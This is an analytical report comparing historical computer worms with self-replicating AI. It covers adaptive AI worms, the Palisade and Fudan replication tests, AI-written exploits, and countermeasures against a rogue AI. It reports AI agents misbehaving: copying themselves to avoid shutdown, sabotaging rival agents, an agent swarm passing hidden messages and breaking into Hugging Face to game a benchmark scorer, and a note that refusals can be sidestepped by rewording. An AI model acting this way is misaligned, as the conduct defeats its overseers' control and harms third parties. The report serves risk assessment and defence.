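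The fixes help only the people who receive them. Halstead and Righetti judge each step of the contest between attackers and defenders separately. AI speeds up writing both exploits, which favours attackers, and patches, which favours defenders. The search for flaws could favour either side. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, defenders gain more, because each patch removes a flaw that attackers were likely to use. But attackers and defenders may find different flaws if they use different models or instructions.

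Installing patches is the slow step, and the one AI speeds up least. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a new model good at finding and exploiting flaws to raise the risk for two weeks to three months after its release. Defenders should start to benefit after about six to twelve months, as software that AI has checked before release replaces older versions. This timetable is a judgement based on how often companies such as Apple and Microsoft release new systems, and nobody has yet measured the effect on worms.

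Giving defenders a new model first is one way to narrow the gap. Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents about a four-month head start before a model's weights became public. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought it would reduce the risk, though several respondents doubted that four months was enough.

Rohlf's view that AI favours defenders may well be right for browsers, phones and large cloud services, because their makers can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix without waiting for the user. That seems unlikely to happen for a $55 TV box whose maker never issues updates. AI may therefore widen the security gap between well-maintained and neglected machines, and a replicating AI would need only the neglected ones.

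### Last resorts

Governments might want more drastic measures if an AI system had already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three options. He considered only measures the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach, and he assumed an AI so dangerous that severe collateral damage might be acceptable.

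The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, perhaps including those in the most important data centres. The pulses would probably do serious damage to the power grid, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts, with good reason, that the option is viable.

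Shutting down the internet would cause less physical destruction but would still disrupt banking, public safety and much else. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes by which other networks reach them. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States.
- **The address directory.** Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns web names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the directory would keep many sites reachable for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
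- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Any of these would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

The remaining option is to attack the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" programs, which would delete it. Defenders could run hunter/killer programs on whole data centres, while the AI would have only the computing power it could steal. But a program with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might also be hard to control.

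The Welchia worm of 2003 is a small precedent. It removed another worm, Blaster, from the machines it infected and then tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most. His scenario assumes an AI far more capable than the slow, error-prone replicators that researchers tested in 2026. He also left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, which he considers probably essential to any real response. Past outbreaks mostly ended through such measures.

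Local measures require many organisations to act together, so Vermeer recommends that they plan before a crisis. They would also have to agree on what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the US president during a simulated worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need.

The Conficker Working Group had no such plan and formed about two months after the worm appeared. If nothing slowed it down, an AI population that doubled every three days would double twenty times in two months, a millionfold increase.

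## What adaptive planning adds

A worm's programmer chooses how it will break in before releasing it, whereas an AI system can examine each machine and choose a method for it. How much this adds to the danger depends on what limited the spread of earlier worms. If they stalled because they could not change their methods, a program that can change them should get further. If they stalled because they lacked a rare kind of exploit, whether AI can produce that kind of exploit matters more than whether it can adapt.

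### How a fixed set of exploits runs out

A classic worm tries the same few methods on every machine, so it can infect only those where at least one method works. N in the growth equation is the number of these machines. A patch lowers N whether or not the worm has reached the patched machines, and the worm cannot replace them with others. Guan and colleagues write that patching the flaws a worm uses has so far been enough to interrupt its spread.

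NotPetya could also spread to machines that already had Microsoft's patch, by logging in with passwords it collected from the memory of infected computers. But it did this only inside an organisation's own network, and if the passwords didn't work, it had nothing else to try.

A simple formula shows what more methods would be worth. Suppose a program knows m ways into a machine, and each works on a share q of machines, independently of the others. The share of machines it can enter is

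1 − (1 − q)^m.

If a program has only one method of entry, which works on 5% of machines, a patch that everyone installs cuts the share it can enter from 5% to zero. With twenty such methods, the program could enter 64% of machines, and losing one would still leave it 62%. Defenders would do far better to halve the share of machines each method works on through general maintenance, which would bring the total down to 40%. These numbers are illustrative, and they overstate the program's reach by assuming the methods work independently, since weaknesses tend to cluster on the same neglected machines.

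Malware has been able to alter itself since about 1990, when virus writers began producing polymorphic viruses. These encrypt each copy with a different key so that antivirus software cannot match it to a known pattern. Metamorphic malware rewrites its own instructions into different ones that do the same job. Both techniques change what the program looks like but not how it breaks into computers. They lower the removal rate g by making copies harder to find, but they do not increase N.

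### The Toronto worm

The worm from Toronto and Cambridge is the fullest test so far of a program that chooses its own methods. Guan and colleagues ran it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network imitated a company's and included Linux servers, Windows servers of various ages and simple internet-connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness. Some of these weaknesses were documented software flaws, including the one WannaCry used. Others were bad practice, such as a default password or a badly configured service. These have no ready-made exploit, so the attacker has to work out what is wrong with that particular machine.

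The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The researchers did not retrain the model, and they withhold its name to avoid helping imitators. Models of this size tend to lose track of what they have already tried. The harness partly compensated by splitting each attack into stages, recording discoveries and supplying guidance on the relevant type of weakness. Copies also shared the passwords they found, and each reserved its target so that two copies did not attack the same machine.

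| Step | Average per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 weaknesses | 82% of attempts |
| Gained administrator access | 23.1 machines | 44% of attempts |
| Started a working copy there | 20.4 machines | 88% of machines it had broken into |

The 23.1 machines are 70% of the network. The paper gives 73.8%, but that is the share of the identified weaknesses. In the longest chains, the worm reached seven generations, with each copy launching the next.

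When a break-in failed, the plan was usually sound. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the weakness and picked a suitable technique but then wrote faulty code or misused a tool. In another quarter, it had identified the kind of weakness but could not locate it. Models that write better code should therefore succeed more often, even if their planning does not improve.

Copies kept retrying the machines that earlier attempts had failed to open. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, four attempts would open 90% of machines. Yet 30% of the network was still closed after a week, so some machines must have stayed closed for reasons that retrying did not change.

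The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Guan and colleagues describe its early growth as linear. It added roughly three machines a day, and having more copies did not noticeably speed it up. The doubling time of 1.6 days, calculated from the first and last counts, is therefore a poor forecast of how the worm would spread on a larger network.

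In the main runs, the worm also did not have to install its own model on captured hardware, which is the hardest part of copying. The researchers had too few GPUs to put real ones in every simulated network, so all copies used a shared pool that the researchers supplied. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm installed its model in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an outbreak starting from a single GPU could be slower than their main runs. The 88% success rate for copying also depends on ready-made tools that packaged and launched the program, while the model handled problems that came up.

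Two further results have no counterpart in the history of worms. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm looked up published information about the flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, one document with public instructions was enough. The model followed instructions rather than discovering anything, but a classic worm can't do even that without an update from its author. Because the AI worm doesn't need such an update, m in the formula can grow after release.

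Several times, the agent also changed its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers therefore enforced the isolation from outside the virtual machines, where the agent had no access. They also checked each infected machine directly, because the worm could have altered its own logs.

### Palisade's tests

Palisade's experiments from May 2026 focused on moving and starting a complete model, the step that the main Toronto runs left out. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. In the basic version, one simulated machine held the agent and the model files, and another ran a small web application with one flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find login details and set up a working copy of the model and harness. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

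| Model | Weights it copied | Success, refusals left out | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 19% | 7% |
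| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The headline rates leave out runs where the model refused the task. Leaving them out is reasonable for a measure of ability, but it makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. Refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because rewording the task as a security exercise could get round them and anyone can retrain such a model to stop refusing.

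Claude's rise from 6% to 81% came from progress in installing software, not in hacking. The three versions of Claude broke into the target in 108 of 109 runs, but Opus 4 usually failed afterwards, while transferring the weights or starting the model. The targets were so easy to break into that the test could not have shown any improvement at that step, so its best-known result provides very little evidence about adaptive attack.

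In one run, Air and colleagues gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy did the same to one in Finland, and the Finnish copy reached one in India. Each target had a different flaw, which the model had to find itself because the prompt contained no exploit code. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

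That is far quicker than the Toronto worm, largely because the researchers had removed the need to search: each machine already had the address of the next target, and each target had a suitable GPU. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would need three attempts on average to produce one successor. Air and colleagues say a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so three attempts might take two or three hours if suitable targets were always available. They think finding such targets on the real internet would probably be the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

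By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published results for later models on either the Toronto or the Palisade test. In the newest replication experiment, Zhou and Freeman's October study of cheap devices, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the cycle but did not have to break in. Claude improved quickly on the copying steps, so Palisade's figures probably understate what current models can do on the same task.

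### Planted flaws and missing defenders

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, described Palisade's test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases". Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that O'Reilly thought the study valuable and probably the first of its kind. But the researchers had planted the flaws in those environments, and he expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He also pointed out that an intruder who sends 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in is very easy to notice.

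Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had no firewall for web traffic, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated attempts. Each application also stored login details for the underlying machine. Real applications rarely do, so an attacker would normally need several more steps to get from the application to the machine.

Air and colleagues have a better answer to the objection that copying a large model would attract attention. Most machines that can run a large model are already used for that, so a 100-gigabyte transfer is routine there. Some of Palisade's agents copied the files directly, while others, without being prompted, downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models. Air and colleagues add that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, much longer than a copy takes to set up. I give that comparison less weight than they do, because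 intruders who last ten days are often trying to stay hidden, and Palisade's agents were not.

O'Reilly was speaking before the Toronto paper appeared. His point about large transfers applies less to that worm, since most of its copies carry no model, but his other objections apply fully. The simulated company had no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody trying to stop the worm, and every machine could reach every other.

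Guan and colleagues reply that they deliberately gave the prototype no means of concealment. It leaves clear traces, such as the same stolen passwords on many machines, and they accept that monitoring software could look for these. They argue that a future attacker could use the model's reasoning to avoid detection as well as to break in. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a model this small can do it, and a model that often writes faulty exploits may also make mistakes in avoiding detection. The researchers accept the criticism of the open network and say that even basic barriers between its parts would substantially limit the worm's reach.

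The planted weaknesses matter most for how fast the worm spread. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent as long on machines without one, it would need about ten weeks to infect as many machines as it did in one week, which would give defenders more time to notice it.

Guan and colleagues argue that the weaknesses they chose are realistic. They drew them from standard lists of flaws that attackers use in practice, and most real attacks rely on known flaws and poor maintenance rather than new discoveries. Other evidence on realistic targets is mixed. Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an AI system named ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live company network, though it used large commercial models and did not replicate. They also cite a 2025 assessment in which none of 17 models completed a full attack against up-to-date defences.

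The critics are right that neither experiment shows what would happen on a defended network. But both show that a program can choose among many methods without a person's help, and this narrower claim is the one that matters for the comparison with worms.

### The scarce ingredient in the worms of 2017

The Toronto worm spreads through a network by finding a different weakness on each machine. WannaCry and NotPetya relied much more on a few exploits that worked on a vast number of machines. According to Halstead and Righetti, EternalBlue, the best-known of those exploits, required no action by the user and gave an attacker the highest level of control in Windows.

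The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue by 2012 and used it for spying for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published the exploit on 14 April. WannaCry followed on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June.

Work on both worms began before the leak. The Russian team started on NotPetya in December 2016. In February 2017, security researchers found an early version of WannaCry that had no means of spreading. The North Koreans had apparently built most of the worm by then, except for that part. The early version is better evidence than the timing alone because it shows what was missing.

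Another worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools. It had no destructive payload, and its author withdrew it within weeks when the press noticed it. The leak therefore led to at least three worms, including WannaCry and NotPetya, which are the only entries from 2009 to 2023 on the list of major worms.

Halstead and Righetti see two possible explanations for the states' behaviour. Russia and North Korea may have had no such exploits, or they may have had some and kept them for espionage. They would have had no reason to save EternalBlue once it was published, because a patch was already available and the exploit was losing value every day. Either way, exploits of this quality were scarce even for governments.

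Their cost supports this. EternalBlue reportedly took NSA analysts nearly a year to develop. Halstead and Righetti do not know how many people worked on it, so they assumed between one and five and estimated a cost of $182,000 to $910,000 in 2012 dollars. That estimate leaves out failed attempts, and the work has become harder since. EternalBlue gave full control by itself, but an attacker today would probably have to link three or four exploits to do the same.

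Prices are higher than that. Brokers who buy exploits and sell them to governments pay at least $1 million for the most powerful ones. The top price at one broker rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million or $9 million (the study gives both figures). A price can include a large profit, so it sets only an upper limit on the development cost. But prices this high show that few people can do the work. Survey respondents put the number of hobbyist hackers at about a million, and if even a small share of them could produce such exploits, the price would collapse.

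In 2016 Google offered $200,000 to anyone who could break into Android phones knowing only their numbers and email addresses. After six months it had no viable entries.

But a damaging worm took more than a good exploit. After April 2017 anyone could download EternalBlue, and some of the world's many lone hackers would surely have liked to release a destructive worm. None managed one as damaging as WannaCry in the month or two before most systems had the patch. WannaCry was full of errors, even though a state's hackers wrote it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it took between three and 25 months of one person's work, so it could have been within a lone professional's reach or well beyond it. An AI system that could write exploits would probably also be able to write the rest of the worm, since both jobs are programming. If it couldn't, some of this obstacle would remain.

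### What Mythos changed

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic called these exploits "crude" because they worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that limits what an attacker can reach. Claude Mythos produced working exploits for the same flaws 181 times.

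Mythos also reduced the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find ways to take over a system remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning.

The most relevant test for worms uses flaws that already have a patch. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and anyone who has not installed the patch remains exposed. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several Claude models 21 recent patches for the core of Windows, without the source code. One of them, Mythos, produced a crash from 18 of the patches, which proves that it had located those flaws. It developed eight of these into exploits that gave a user with few rights full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in model usage, or about $2,000 each.

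No other Claude model in the test produced a complete Windows exploit. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had made publicly available, came close in several attempts. It produced two exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, while Mythos produced eight.

The $2,000 is not comparable with the cost of EternalBlue because all the Windows flaws in the test were local. To use them, an attacker would already have to be running code on the machine, whereas a worm needs to get in from outside. Mythos has also written an exploit that does this, giving full remote control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user. But FreeBSD runs on only a small fraction of servers, far fewer than the ten million systems in Halstead and Righetti's definition of an elite exploit. As of their study, no exploit that Anthropic had described met every part of that definition.

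Even so, WannaCry exploited a known flaw. It came 59 days after the patch and infected machines that still lacked it. Suppose owners patch the same share of the remaining machines each day, and 90% of all machines are patched after 90 days. Then 97% are still open the day after the patch is released, and 22% on day 59. Under this assumption, if a worm's author had a model that could exploit a remote flaw overnight, the worm would start with more than four times as many targets as one that arrived after 59 days.

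Companies that patch quickly are also exposed. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11. Firefox's fixes appear in its public source code before most users receive them, and the median gap was 19 days for the patches in the study. Mythos produced its first exploit for one of the flaws those patches fixed in under an hour.

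Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations. It later released a public version, Fable, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Such controls can slow the spread of hacking ability, but they would not apply to an equally capable open-weight model.

An attacker would not have to put such a model inside the worm. One person with access to the model could use it to develop the exploit beforehand, then build the exploit into an ordinary program of a few kilobytes, which would spread as fast as the old worms did. The hardware demands that Jeff Watkins described to Live Science are a reason to worry less about a runaway Mythos, but they would not prevent a small worm from carrying an exploit that Mythos wrote.

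### Whether human operators already supply the adaptation

People who run malware have always been able to change its methods. Conficker's makers sent out a new version when defenders took over its web addresses, and ransomware gangs often work through a victim's network by hand. So one could argue that AI only makes this work easier. O'Reilly came close to this argument when he remarked that malware had been copying itself for decades. Watkins, too, worries less about AI systems roaming the internet than about human attackers who use them.

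Guan and colleagues argue partly from cost. Experts can tailor an attack to one organisation, but doing so for thousands would be too expensive. An ordinary worm reaches thousands of machines but attacks them all the same way. Their worm tailors its attack to each target and runs on stolen computing power, so another victim costs the attacker nothing. If a skilled person needed one working day for each of the 230,000 machines that WannaCry infected, the job would take about 1,000 years.

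Tailoring an attack to each target is worth the effort only when no single exploit opens many machines. Conficker's operators could write one update for millions of machines, and an attacker with an exploit like EternalBlue does not need to study each target. But since automatic updates became common, usually no single exploit has opened many machines, and that is a large part of why big worms became rare.

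Planning can therefore partly replace the elite exploits that worms were missing. The Toronto worm spread without one by exploiting ordinary weaknesses. This made it slower, taking days to do what WannaCry's exploit could do in minutes, and it has worked only on a network where nobody tried to stop it. But the scarcity of elite exploits, which explains much of the quiet after 2009, would not hold back a worm of this type.

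AI also leaves fewer decisions to people. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six points in each operation. The Toronto worm ran for a week without anyone stepping in. No clear line separates a tool that makes operators more productive from a program that runs without them, and each generation of models needs less human involvement.

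Working without human operators helps a worm most after defenders respond. A sinkhole cuts a botnet off from its operators, and the infected machines then repeat their last instructions until somebody cleans them. A worm that does its planning on the machines it has captured would keep looking for new ways to break into others. But a small model plans much less well than an experienced criminal, and the Toronto worm's mistakes suggest that a competent security team would usually stop it today.

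The objection is correct that adaptation is not new, and the record of organised hacking groups is evidence that skill at breaking in does not automatically lead to catastrophe. But those groups worked with small teams, and the worms that reached millions of machines could not tailor their attacks. The record contains almost no attacks that combined tailoring with that scale, so in this respect the history of worms makes replicating AI look safer than it is. A trial against a defended network, with people free to patch, block and investigate while the worm runs, would show by how much, but nobody appears to have published one.

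## From infected machines to serious harm: payloads, motives and goals

The number of machines a program infects is a poor guide to the harm it does, which depends at least as much on the payload and on what the people behind it want. Conficker infected about ten million computers and did almost nothing with them, while NotPetya infected fewer than a tenth as many and caused about $10 billion in damage. Thirteen of the 17 major worms did no damage to the data on infected machines, so the record mostly covers malware that spread widely but whose makers wanted something other than destruction.

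### Why most payloads were mild

A worm that wrecks a machine can't use it to spread. A payload that disables machines at a rate d adds to the removal rate in the growth equation, so the outbreak grows only while b is greater than g + d. This matters little for a fast worm. The Witty worm of 2004 overwrote random parts of its victims' disks, yet it infected nearly all of the roughly 12,000 vulnerable machines within 45 minutes. NotPetya usually waited between ten minutes and an hour before restarting a computer and locking its disk, which gave it time to infect others nearby.

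An AI that replicates slowly would have less freedom to damage its hosts. If each copy needs 4.3 days to produce another, then to keep spreading, the AI would have to leave each host working for longer than that on average, or hold back the damage until a set date.

For ordinary worms, then, destruction was technically easy, and most makers had no use for it.

| Worm | Maker | Apparent aim | What happened to the maker |
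|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | American graduate student | Measuring the internet | Probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000 |
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | Student in Manila | Passwords for internet access he could not afford | Nothing, as the Philippines had no law against it |
| Sasser (2004) | German teenager | Reputation, and rivalry with other worm writers | Suspended sentence of 21 months |
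| Conficker (2008) | Ukrainian criminal group | A botnet to make money with | No known conviction for writing it |
| WannaCry (2017) | North Korean state hackers | Ransom payments | American charges, with the suspect out of reach |
| NotPetya (2017) | Russian military intelligence | Damage to Ukraine | American charges against six officers, none arrested |

Only NotPetya's makers set out to do serious economic damage, and they were targeting one country. Halstead and Righetti nevertheless expect that many people would release a data-damaging worm if AI made it easy, because individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005. That history shows that plenty of people will release a worm, but it is weaker evidence that they would choose to damage data. Only two of the 13 major worms from those years did so, and a bug disabled part of the payload in one of them. Even so, it would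 not take many people. If there are a million hobbyist hackers and one in 100,000 wants to destroy data, that is ten people.

Mistakes also limited some outbreaks, as WannaCry's kill switch did, but they can make others worse. Robert Tappan Morris worried that administrators would protect their computers by making them falsely report that they already had his worm, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and the worm brought machines to a halt in an experiment that people might otherwise have barely noticed.

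### Too large to use

The sentences in the table were mostly light and did not stop hobbyists from releasing more worms. Professional criminals had more to lose. Conficker's first version skipped computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, presumably so that its makers would avoid trouble with their local police.

Their botnet then grew so large that it became hard to use. In February 2009 Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to a conviction. Newspapers warned of a possible attack on 1 April, when infected machines would start checking a much longer list of web addresses for orders, but nothing dramatic happened that day. Later that month the group used some of the machines to install a spam program and fake antivirus software, then stopped after a few weeks.

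By then Conficker had reached computers belonging to the French navy, the British Ministry of Defence and hospitals in Sheffield. Its operators could have used that access to do a good deal of harm, but they chose not to.

### How victims recovered

Even destructive payloads mostly destroyed things that people could replace. Maersk lost nearly all of its computer network to NotPetya. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. They ran the business by hand in the meantime, and shipping volumes fell by only about 20%.

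Maersk was also lucky. The worm had wiped almost every copy of the central directory that controlled who could log in to what. One copy survived in its Ghana office because a power cut had taken the office offline before the worm could reach it.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 disabled 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate, about as many as Conficker infected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but about 99% of the affected systems were running again within ten days. The update had left data intact, and CrowdStrike helped with the repair. Neither would be true in an attack, so ten days is closer to a best case for recovery than to a typical one.

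This part of the record does carry over to AI, because an offline backup works equally well whether a person or a program wiped the original. But people restored those systems while nobody was attacking them. An intruder who is still active could wipe them again, or find the backups first, as ransomware gangs already try to do.

### Worst-case estimates

*A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), by Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, estimates that a well-designed worm could do $50 billion or more in direct damage to the United States, about 0.4% of American output that year. Weaver and Paxson assumed that the worm attacked widely used Windows services and carried a highly destructive payload, and they called their estimates approximations at best. Indirect damage could also be large, since four-fifths of NotPetya's measured cost fell on firms it had not infected. At the same ratio, the total would be $250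 billion, or 2% of output, though nobody knows whether the ratio would hold if a worm hit most firms at once.

Halstead and Righetti considered how much damage the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya could have done with modest changes to their code. Without its kill switch, WannaCry would have kept spreading after the first seven hours. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but they could have left that restriction out. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst versions of either worm could plausibly have cost on the order of $100 billion.

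A rough check supports the figure. NotPetya cost about $17,000 per machine, so a $100 billion loss corresponds to about six million machines, roughly ten times as many as NotPetya infected but fewer than Conficker infected.

The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so a loss of $100 billion is a little under 0.1% of annual output, or about seven hours' worth. The pandemic shrank the world economy by about 3% in 2020, roughly thirty times as much in proportion, and organised society kept going.

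At $17,000 per machine, causing damage equal to a tenth of world output would take about 700 million machines, half of all the computers that run Windows. The cost per machine would change long before that point. Most of the additional machines would be home computers, whose loss costs far less. But if enough firms failed together, each further failure would cost more, because customers could no longer turn to a rival that still worked.

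Civilizational harm would therefore require electricity, water, food distribution and payments to fail in many countries at once, and to stay down for longer than stored supplies and emergency generators last. Something would also have to keep people from repairing them, so a larger NotPetya would not be enough. After the worms on record did their damage, people had time to rebuild. A replicating AI that worked out how to break back into restored systems would take away that time, which makes its persistence more worrying than the size of its initial attack.

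### What a program with aims could do

A worm's author decides in advance what it will do on each machine, though its behavior can depend on what it finds there or on the date. Stuxnet stayed inactive unless it found the right industrial equipment, and Code Red switched from spreading to attacking the White House website on the twentieth of each month. But somebody had to foresee the target or the date and write a test for it, which in Stuxnet's case required detailed knowledge of the Natanz plant.

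An AI system could read the files on a machine it had infected, work out that the machine belonged to a hospital or a shipping company, and choose how to use it based on that. This would raise the harm per machine, perhaps by a lot. Eight companies accounted for most of NotPetya's measured damage outside Ukraine and Russia, and it hit them by accident.

Such a program could also wait, and defenders might notice nothing while it did. In late July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had internet access during security tests. In August it found a fourth, from January. Anthropic keeps records of its models' actions, but it still took about seven months to notice that case.

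An AI might copy itself to achieve some other goal. Rohlf is sceptical that AI systems will seek power, but he accepts that an agent might see hardware and software failures as a threat to its task and run its work on several machines to reduce the risk. On this view, an AI could replicate without any wish to survive, because copies would make it more likely to finish its task.

Rohlf also doubts that the prospect of arrest would deter an AI agent as it does people, and he argues that governments should therefore rely less on deterrence against cybercrime in general. If he is right, Conficker's history offers no reassurance about AI, because Conficker's makers held back for fear of prison. That fear might still deter people from releasing an AI, but only if investigators could trace it to them.

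### Whether a replicator would protect what it runs on

However, a self-replicating AI that aims to keep running has good reason to leave infrastructure alone, at least until it can do without the people who maintain it. Its copies need electricity, working networks and, in the long run, factories that make chips, so bringing down the power grid would shut them down too. Many goals also involve no destruction. A replicator might only seek computing time for some harmless calculation.

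The argument works best for a single program that plans far ahead. Many copies acting separately can ruin a resource they all depend on. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests, sent up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

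Something similar happened by accident at OpenAI on 4 July 2026. Agents in the company's tests needed an internal software store, but they used it so heavily, partly to pass messages to one another, that it stopped working. The outage led to a security investigation, and OpenAI erased the messages.

A program could also preserve infrastructure without leaving people in charge of it. For example, it could keep the power on while resisting every attempt to delete its copies. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a sudden collapse than to doubt that people could lose control of important systems.

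### What AI agents have gone after so far

Researchers have begun to gather evidence on this by observing what AI agents do when a task gives them a reason to break rules. For replication, what matters is whether agents copy themselves without being asked.

The Fudan study's best-known result is that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. Pan and colleagues told each system to do so but did not explain how. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion, so the result is good evidence about ability. It does not show whether the systems would copy themselves without being told to.

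They also tried some less direct prompts. In one scenario they told the system to avoid being shut down but did not mention copying, and in some runs it copied itself to comply. Replication was then a means to a goal, but the researchers had supplied that goal. In the scenario that comes closest to unprompted copying, the system had an unrelated task and signs that it would soon be shut down.

Pan and colleagues report successful copies in both scenarios. Their agent software may have encouraged the copying. At every step, it made the model list what it still lacked for its goal and plan three moves ahead, which pushes a model to look for obstacles, including obvious ones such as a coming shutdown. The result is still relevant because developers use similar software for ordinary work.

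Anthropic ran a test in which three Claude agents had to convert the same program into different programming languages. Nobody mentioned copying or survival, and the agents did not know about one another at first. Each soon concluded that someone was sabotaging its work, and they began to fight back by locking one another's accounts and running scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. One instance of Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its version of the program as a rival's so that the rival's defences would leave it alone.

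Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. The agents wrote it as a weapon, much as a human programmer would, and the models did not copy their own weights. They were only trying to finish the conversion. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or did not end at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had shut out the rest and then let them back in. The tendency to escalate therefore varied greatly between models from one company, so a rate measured on one model would be a poor guide to the next.

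### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident happened in July 2026, during a test at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. The three researchers were working for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specific software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, an interview with Ajeya Cotra, cites the benchmark authors' estimate that 30% to 40% were impossible. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave one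 another messages in the software store, and about 700 went on to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

They wanted a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

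Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 66 in generally useful credentials or infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, but even with moderate errors, most of the agents would still have been interested in the scorer.

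The agents showed little sign of wanting to survive. Several risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn something about the scorer. One agreed to do this even though it had a large budget left, because it thought it had already spoiled its chances. The agents weren't trying to cause destruction either. One decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen login details.

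No agent appears to have copied its own model. Cotra says the agents also lacked permission to start new agents during the period she studied, and thinks they would probably have done so if they could. Their software and notes lasted, however. Agents passed their findings to others before their runs ended, and a later group, running on a different model, found the old messages on 19 July and built on them.

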